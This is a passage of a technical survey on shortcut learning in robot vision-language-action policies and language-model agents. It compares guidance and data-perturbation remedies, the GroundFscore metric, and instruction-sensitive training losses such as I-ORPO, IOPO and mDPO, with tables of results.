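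a′ = a + 5g − d

Suppose the object has moved to the right, but the policy predicts a movement of 3 cm to the left, towards the object's old place. Without the grounding pathway, the policy predicts 4 cm to the left, so g is 1 cm to the right. Without the direct pathway, it predicts 1 cm to the left, so d is 2 cm to the left. The guided movement is then 4 cm to the right (−3 + 5 + 2).

Counterfactual Action Guidance, which amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, can do the opposite. If the two effects add up, the prediction with no instruction is 2 cm to the left. The whole instruction moves the arm 1 cm further left, and guidance at a scale of 1.5 increases the total movement to 3.5 cm.

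Pathway-separated guidance raised success from 16.6% to 40.8% across all ten Object tasks with moved objects. The share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the target rose from 22.0% to 52.6%. The researchers had used some of these episodes to choose the weights. On episodes that shared no task or starting state with those, the share in which the gripper first closed on the target rose from 18.2% to 42.5%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

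Guidance leaves the weights unchanged, so it allows a clean comparison of both shortcuts. The table gives the share of episodes in which the arm first went to the right target, averaged over the Object, Goal and Spatial suites. It also includes residual semantic steering, from Zhan and colleagues, for comparison, although that method uses a separately fine-tuned version of π0.5.

| Policy | Instruction changed | Object moved |
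|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 44.6% | 62.6% |
| With Counterfactual Action Guidance | 47.7% | 61.1% |
| With pathway-separated guidance | 50.4% | 76.5% |
| With residual semantic steering | 58.8% | 78.7% |

Pathway-separated guidance and residual semantic steering improved both scores, which is evidence against a general trade-off between the two shortcuts. Counterfactual Action Guidance raised one score and lowered the other, but the decrease is small enough to be noise. Its effects on individual objects were much larger. Correct reaches for a moved can of soup fell from 21 of 50 to 5, and in most of the failures the agent reached for the soup's old location. Correct reaches for a moved carton of orange juice rose from 14 to 47. The soup result is the closest these experiments come to showing an agent switch shortcuts, but it involves one object and no training.

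Training can also improve both, as Kondoh and colleagues' CounterAlign did on changed tasks and with moved objects.

Xu and colleagues conjectured that LangForce suppresses useful visual cues, but they based this on a comparison between different models. In RoboFollow's retest, LangForce scored the same as its own baseline architecture after objects changed places. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe APT as lowering the score for moved objects from π0.5's 62.6% to 54.9%, but APT is built on a different vision-language model than π0.5.

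### Three changes to the data

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete before-and-after test, covering three shortcuts in robot arms. In salience capture, the arm reaches for an object close to its wrist camera instead of the named one. In noun lock-in, it picks up the bowl when told to push it, because every training instruction about the bowl was to pick it up. In motor inertia, the gripper closes on nothing and the arm lifts anyway, because in successful demonstrations the arm always lifts after the gripper closes.

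Their method, PerturBot, makes a separate change to the training data for each shortcut:

- Visual perturbation adds a distracting object to the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded movement remains correct.
- Detailed captions describe the action, the object and its position, for example by specifying which mug the left hand grasps and where.
- Trajectory expansion adds segments of random and failed movements, with labels for what the arm actually did. A failed attempt to pick up a bowl might supply a segment labelled "move the empty gripper left and open it".

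Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with every combination of these changes, keeping the number of training steps the same. A real robot then had to put a named object into a named container in 50 new layouts, each with six objects and three containers. They measured salience errors and motor errors in separate sets of 50 trials. The ± values are half-widths of 95% intervals.

| Training | Success | Salience errors | Motor errors |
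|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% ± 14 | 68% ± 13 | 82% ± 11 |
| Visual perturbation | 52% ± 14 | 36% ± 13 | 80% ± 11 |
| Captions | 54% ± 14 | 62% ± 14 | 78% ± 11 |
| Trajectory expansion | 56% ± 14 | 64% ± 13 | 44% ± 14 |
| Visual and captions | 64% ± 13 | 30% ± 13 | 76% ± 12 |
| Visual and trajectory | 66% ± 13 | 34% ± 13 | 40% ± 14 |
| Captions and trajectory | 68% ± 13 | 58% ± 14 | 38% ± 14 |
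| All three | 84% ± 10 | 20% ± 11 | 24% ± 12 |
| Control: noise and dropout | 44% ± 14 | 60% ± 14 | 82% ± 11 |
| Control: twice the demonstrations | 48% ± 14 | 66% ± 13 | 80% ± 11 |
| Control: no wrist camera | 26% ± 12 | 12% ± 9 | 88% ± 9 |

This is good evidence for persistence. Visual perturbation nearly halved salience errors but barely changed motor errors, while trajectory expansion did the reverse. Neither shortcut grew when the other shrank. However, the test could have missed a modest increase, because each rate comes from only 50 trials and motor errors started at 82%, which left little room for them to rise. The intervals also reflect only the choice of test cases, not differences between training runs.

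The controls make it unlikely that extra data or general regularisation explains the main results. The full method raised success by 42 points, while noise and dropout changed it by two and doubling the demonstrations changed it by six. The separate gains from the three components add up to 36 points. The six-point difference from the full method is well within the uncertainty, so it is weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' claim that the gains compound.

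More demonstrations of the same kind also left the shortcuts largely in place. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 125 to 1,000, success with ordinary fine-tuning rose from 30% to 48%, but salience errors fell only from 74% to 66% and motor errors from 86% to 80%. With PerturBot, success rose from 48% to 96%, salience errors fell from 38% to 14%, and motor errors fell from 46% to 18%.

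Removing the wrist camera gave the fewest salience errors but also the lowest success rate. Liu and colleagues also tested the policies with the former distractor as the requested object. The policy without a wrist camera selected it in only 48% of trials, compared with 88% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90% with PerturBot. Removing the camera had reduced salience errors by taking away information the policy needed, while PerturBot reduced them without losing that information.

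### Scoring a policy for changing only when it should

To detect this kind of false success, Liu and colleagues propose GroundFscore, which compares a policy's predicted actions before and after an edit to its input. Some edits shouldn't change the action, such as adding a distractor away from the arm's path. Others should change it by a known amount, such as moving the target. The score combines two quantities, both limited to the range from 0 to 1:

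R = average of ‖Δ‖ / ‖a*‖, over edits that should not change the action

S = average of (Δ · Δ*) / ‖Δ*‖², over edits that should change it

GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

Here Δ is the change in the policy's action, a* is the correct action before the edit, and Δ* is the change the edit requires. R measures unwanted responses, and S measures how much of the required change the policy makes.

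Suppose the correct action is a 5 cm movement and adding a distractor shifts the policy's action by 1 cm, so R is 1/5, or 0.2. When the target moves, the correct action shifts 4 cm to the right, but the policy's action shifts 2 cm to the right and 1 cm forward. S counts only the shift in the required direction, so it is (2 × 4 + 1 × 0)/16, or 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62.

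A policy that ignores its input never changes its action, so R and S are both zero. Keeping the same action is correct for edits that shouldn't matter, but the policy's score is still 2 × 0 × 1/(0 + 1) = 0. A policy that changes its action greatly after every edit also scores zero once R reaches 1.

For edits to the camera images, the score was 0.28 ± 0.04 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.51 ± 0.04 with visual perturbation and 0.62 ± 0.04 with all three changes. The policy without the wrist camera scored only 0.16 ± 0.03, although it made the fewest salience errors. Across 36 trained policies, GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding failures in robot trials designed to expose shortcuts, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. GroundFscore is therefore probably the better predictor of these failures, but the size of its advantage is uncertain (a difference of 0.41, with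 a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.68). All 36 policies came from one project, and the visual edits resemble the distractors that PerturBot adds in training, so the correlation may be lower for other remedies.

GroundFscore can test only the cues that researchers think to edit. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes the same limit in most evaluations of shortcut remedies, which check whether a model avoids known shortcuts but not whether it uses the right features. This limit matters most when an old shortcut returns through a new cue, which none of these robot experiments measures. Gerigk and colleagues' task scrubbing, for example, left the cue in the policy's visual features. Researchers could check whether the shortcut returns by training the scrubbed policy further on ordinary demonstrations, then repeating the test with the original cue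 and others, such as lighting or table colour.

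## Do these remedies carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent reads text, and sometimes screenshots, and writes a response, which may be an answer, a command for another program or a click on a screen. It can learn a counterpart of the scene shortcut. If nearly every recorded session with a full shopping basket ends in a purchase, the agent can learn to buy whatever is in the basket, even when the user only asked it to compare prices. The format of a task can be just as revealing. Two sentences followed by the labels "yes" and "no" narrow down the right response before the model reads any instruction.

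The analogy between robot policies and language-model agents has limits. A language model receives the instruction and its context as one sequence, so words in the context can look like instructions. Its pretraining data also includes many requests followed by suitable replies, while a robot policy has to learn most of its movements from demonstrations. Researchers have tested close counterparts of several remedies on written responses, with mixed results. Their main experiments don't include agents that operate computers or call tools, so the case for using the remedies on those agents rests on analogy.

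### Learning the format instead of the task

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on pairs of instructions and responses. Two studies in 2023 examined how much of the instruction this training needs. Both used a collection of several hundred language tasks, each with a written definition, and tested models on tasks that were not used in training.

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) replaced the definition of each classification task with a list of possible labels and removed the definitions of most other tasks. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models given the full definitions. Training on one example per task raised accuracy on classification tasks from 13% to 43%, but guessing at random among the valid labels scored 42.6%. Most of the gain could therefore have come from learning to answer in the right format.

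Poor formatting can also hide an ability. An older model, T0, scored 34.0% on the same tasks, below random guessing, because it often gave an answer that wasn't one of the labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to valid labels, it scored 51.3%.

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) retrained three models after removing different parts of the definitions. The scores measure overlap with the reference answers, out of 100.

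| Task definition | 0.4 billion parameters | 0.8 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| Words shuffled | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Only category, domain, reasoning type and labels | 40.5 | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| Label information removed | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| None | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |

The complete definition raised the smallest model's score by 1.5 points and the largest model's by 9.3, so larger models relied on it more. Most of the gain came from the label information. In a separate test, a program deleted about 60% of the words in the definitions, and the largest model's score rose from 50.3 to 53.1.

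These results are weaker evidence of neglect than they appear, because the prompts in both experiments also contained two worked examples of the task. If the examples reveal the task, the definition adds little, just as an instruction adds little in a scene with only one task. A model can then use its prompt well without relying on the definition.

Kung and Peng's test of Alpaca fits this explanation. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 varied instructions rather than on this collection. Simplifying the definitions at test time lowered its score from 44.4 to 34.8 on tasks that require free text, even though one worked example remained. Varied instructions may have taught it to rely more on the definitions.

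### What pretraining already supplies

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses, each preceded by an empty instruction. At test time the model received real instructions, and a language model compared its answers with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version. The model trained without instructions won 43.3% of the comparisons, where equal quality would give 50%. The pretrained model without any fine-tuning won 2.4%.

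A robot policy trained without instructions, like the masked one of Lian and colleagues, would get no training signal connecting words with particular movements. Llama, by contrast, had apparently learned the connection between requests and replies before fine-tuning began. The pretrained model assigned a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to a response to a random other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning.

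But a random response is an easy negative, like a route from a different part of the building. If the instruction asks for a recipe that serves six, the model can reject a poem without checking the number of servings. The result therefore shows that pretraining teaches the model to match responses to instructions broadly, but not that it teaches the model to match fine details.

Pretraining may help less when the outputs are unfamiliar. VLAs also start from pretrained vision-language models, but many still take the scene shortcut after learning to produce motor actions. Clicks and program commands are closer to ordinary text than motor actions are, so computer-use agents may fall in between. This is a conjecture, and the scores from 2023 and 2024 don't show whether it holds for the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026.

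### Corrupted instructions as negatives

Navigation researchers made hard negatives by editing instructions, and *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024) does the same for long pieces of writing. GPT-4 wrote an instruction with about ten constraints for each of 20,000 human-written texts, much as a speaker model describes a recorded path. GPT-4 then changed each constraint slightly so that the text no longer satisfied it.

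Their training method, I-ORPO, adds a comparison between the correct instruction x⁺ and the corrupted one x⁻ to the ordinary loss on the text y:

L = L_ordinary − λ log σ( log [odds(y | x⁺) / odds(y | x⁻)] )

Here odds(y | x) is P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x)), σ is the logistic function, and λ is 0.4. If the response is equally probable under both instructions, the log σ term adds 0.69 to the loss before weighting by λ. If the odds of the response are four times as high under the correct instruction, the term adds only 0.22. This comparison uses the probability of the response itself, unlike a contrastive loss on an encoder, so it trains the part of the model that acts.

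Pham and colleagues measured how often a model gave the human text a higher probability under the correct instruction. With a single constraint in each instruction, the rate was 62.5% for the original 7-billion-parameter model, 81.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 98.4% after I-ORPO. The I-ORPO model was trained on instructions with one constraint, while the fine-tuned model was trained on varying numbers, so familiarity with the format may explain part of the gap between them. With all the constraints present and only one corrupted, the rates were 90.4%, 91.0% and 98.3%, respectively.

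Human readers judged that I-ORPO's texts satisfied 68% of the constraints, about the same as the 67% for texts from ordinary fine-tuning. They preferred I-ORPO's texts for coherence 72% of the time, so the training did change the writing.

The length of the texts can explain why the two measures disagree. If the correct instruction raises the log-probability of each token by only 0.001, the increase over 4,000 tokens adds up to 4, which makes the whole text about 55 times as probable. The model then ranks the instructions correctly but chooses almost the same words under either one. The edits may also have left traces in the wording that the model could recognise without checking the text. Pham and colleagues leave the influence of surface features, such as instruction length, to future work.

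### Comparing two instructions and two responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour a preferred response over a rejected one for the same instruction. It gives each response a reward that depends on how much more probable the response has become than under a fixed reference model:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). If the preferred responses share a style, the model can lower this loss by favouring that style regardless of the instruction.

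Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, instead use two instructions that differ in a few constraints, each with its own response. Their loss simplifies to

L = −log σ( r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) − r(x₁, y₂) − r(x₂, y₁) )

Suppose x₁ is an instruction to write three sentences and x₂ is an instruction to write three bullet points, but the model's reward is 2 for the sentences and 0 for the bullet points under both instructions. A DPO comparison under x₁ alone has a loss of only 0.13, even though the rewards don't depend on the instruction. In IOPO the rewards cancel and the loss is 0.69. Training can lower this loss only by making the model's preference between the responses depend on the instruction.

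An ablation helps separate the effect of the new loss from that of the paired data. It keeps both instructions and both responses but compares only responses. These pairs are the text equivalent of giving one scene two instructions, since each response is right for one instruction and wrong for the other. IFEval has 541 prompts and uses a program to check whether each answer meets the constraints. TRACE, which Zhang and colleagues built, uses GPT-4o as the judge, and the table includes only its instructions with several constraints. The figures are success rates for Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in that order.

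| Training | IFEval | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.6%, 74.3% | 54.5%, 52.9% |
| DPO | 52.7%, 71.5% | 67.2%, 69.2% |
| Paired data, comparing responses only | 56.7%, 77.9% | 67.1%, 69.0% |
| IOPO | 59.9%, 78.2% | 68.9%, 70.7% |

On IFEval, Qwen scores 7.2 points higher than with DPO, and Llama scores 6.7 points higher. The paired data account for 4.0 and 6.4 of those points, and comparing instructions as well adds the other 3.2 and 0.3. Each score has a sampling error of about two points. On TRACE, the paired data bring no gain, but the complete loss, which also compares instructions, brings nearly two points. The IFEval results deserve more weight because a program checks the responses, rather than a language model. On Suri's long texts, GPT-4o agreed with human judgements about constraints only 39% of the time, although TRACE may be easier to judge.

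IOPO's results are good evidence that this kind of training improves compliance with written constraints, though much of the benefit on IFEval seems to come from the data. IOPO needs about four times the memory of ordinary fine-tuning, and training took 34 hours instead of 15.

### Similar losses with a different effect

A contrastive loss doesn't necessarily make a model more sensitive to its instructions. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses one that aims to keep a model's answer the same when the wording of an instruction changes. The positives have the same input and answer but a paraphrased instruction, while the hard negatives have the same instruction but a different input and answer. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, the method raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points when a program replaced words in the instruction with similar ones,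 and by smaller amounts for other changes.

A model could satisfy this contrastive loss while ignoring the instruction, because the input and answer alone separate every positive from every negative. The method still trains the model to produce the right answer, which may require the instruction, but the added loss only teaches it to respond the same way when an instruction is reworded, not to respond differently when the meaning changes. An agent needs to do both, since "delete the draft" and "remove the draft" should lead to the same click and "send the draft" to a different one.

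Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, trained models to predict the instruction as well as the response. This looks like the instruction reconstruction that navigation researchers used, but the order is reversed. For an instruction x and response y, the loss is

−log P(x, y) = −log P(x) − log P(y | x)

The second term is ordinary instruction tuning. The added term, −log P(x), doesn't depend on the response, because the model predicts the instruction before any response appears. It therefore can't teach the model to check whether the response matches the instruction.

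The method still often helped. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of an older model, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% with one training set and from 21.5% to 30.8% with another. With the 1,030 examples that Hewitt and colleagues also used, the win rate stayed at about 33%. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, since training loss was higher and loss on new data was lower. Adding random noise to the model's inputs, a regulariser with no linguistic content, did better than the instruction loss on two of the seven training sets in their main comparison. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) varies how much the prompt and the response each count toward the loss, across 525 trained models.

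### Preference training that ignored the image

The closest parallel to the scene shortcut is in models that answer questions about images, though the neglected input there is the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 10,000 preferences, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on a test of image questions, so the preferred answers evidently had features that the model could learn from the text alone.

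Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes. With m⁺ as the original image, m⁻ as a cropped version that has lost relevant content, and q as the question, the added loss is

−log σ( r(m⁺, q, y) − r(m⁻, q, y) )

Both sides use the same answer y, so a general preference for its style cancels out. Another term keeps the preferred answer from becoming less probable during training.

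| Model and training | Score out of 6 | Answers with invented content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before | 2.11 | 58% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% |
| 7 billion parameters, before | 2.19 | 57% |
| DPO | 2.14 | 65% |
| mDPO | 2.39 | 54% |

The gain is much larger for the smaller model. In a separate test, that model's descriptions covered fewer of the objects in the image (67.4% compared with 74.1% after DPO), so mentioning fewer objects may explain part of the drop in invented content. Wang and colleagues suggest that the same comparison could help wherever a model has several inputs and neglects one.

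### From written responses to clicks

For a computer-use agent, the neglected input would be the instruction. One could keep the screen s and the recorded action a, and compare the user's instruction ℓ with another instruction ℓ′:

−log σ( r(s, ℓ, a) − r(s, ℓ′, a) )

The experiments in I-ORPO and mDPO involve single responses, so applying their methods to agents is an extrapolation. A session on a computer has many steps, and most of them may be correct under both instructions. Suppose ℓ is "buy this lamp" and ℓ′ is "find a cheaper lamp". If both sessions begin by opening the shop's website, that action is a false negative for ℓ′, and the loss would wrongly make it less likely. The comparison belongs at the step where the tasks diverge, as in CAST, which looks for points where a robot could have done something else.

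The data would also need a correct action for ℓ′. Otherwise the agent could learn not to press "Buy" without learning to search for another lamp. Such pairs are easier to collect in software than on a robot, because a researcher can save the state of a test website and restore it for each instruction. The same setup can test whether the agent, starting from the saved basket page, presses "Buy" when told to buy the lamp and searches when told to find a cheaper one. Repeating the test with the button moved or the page redesigned would show whether the agent reads the screen or has memorised a sequence of clicks for each instruction.
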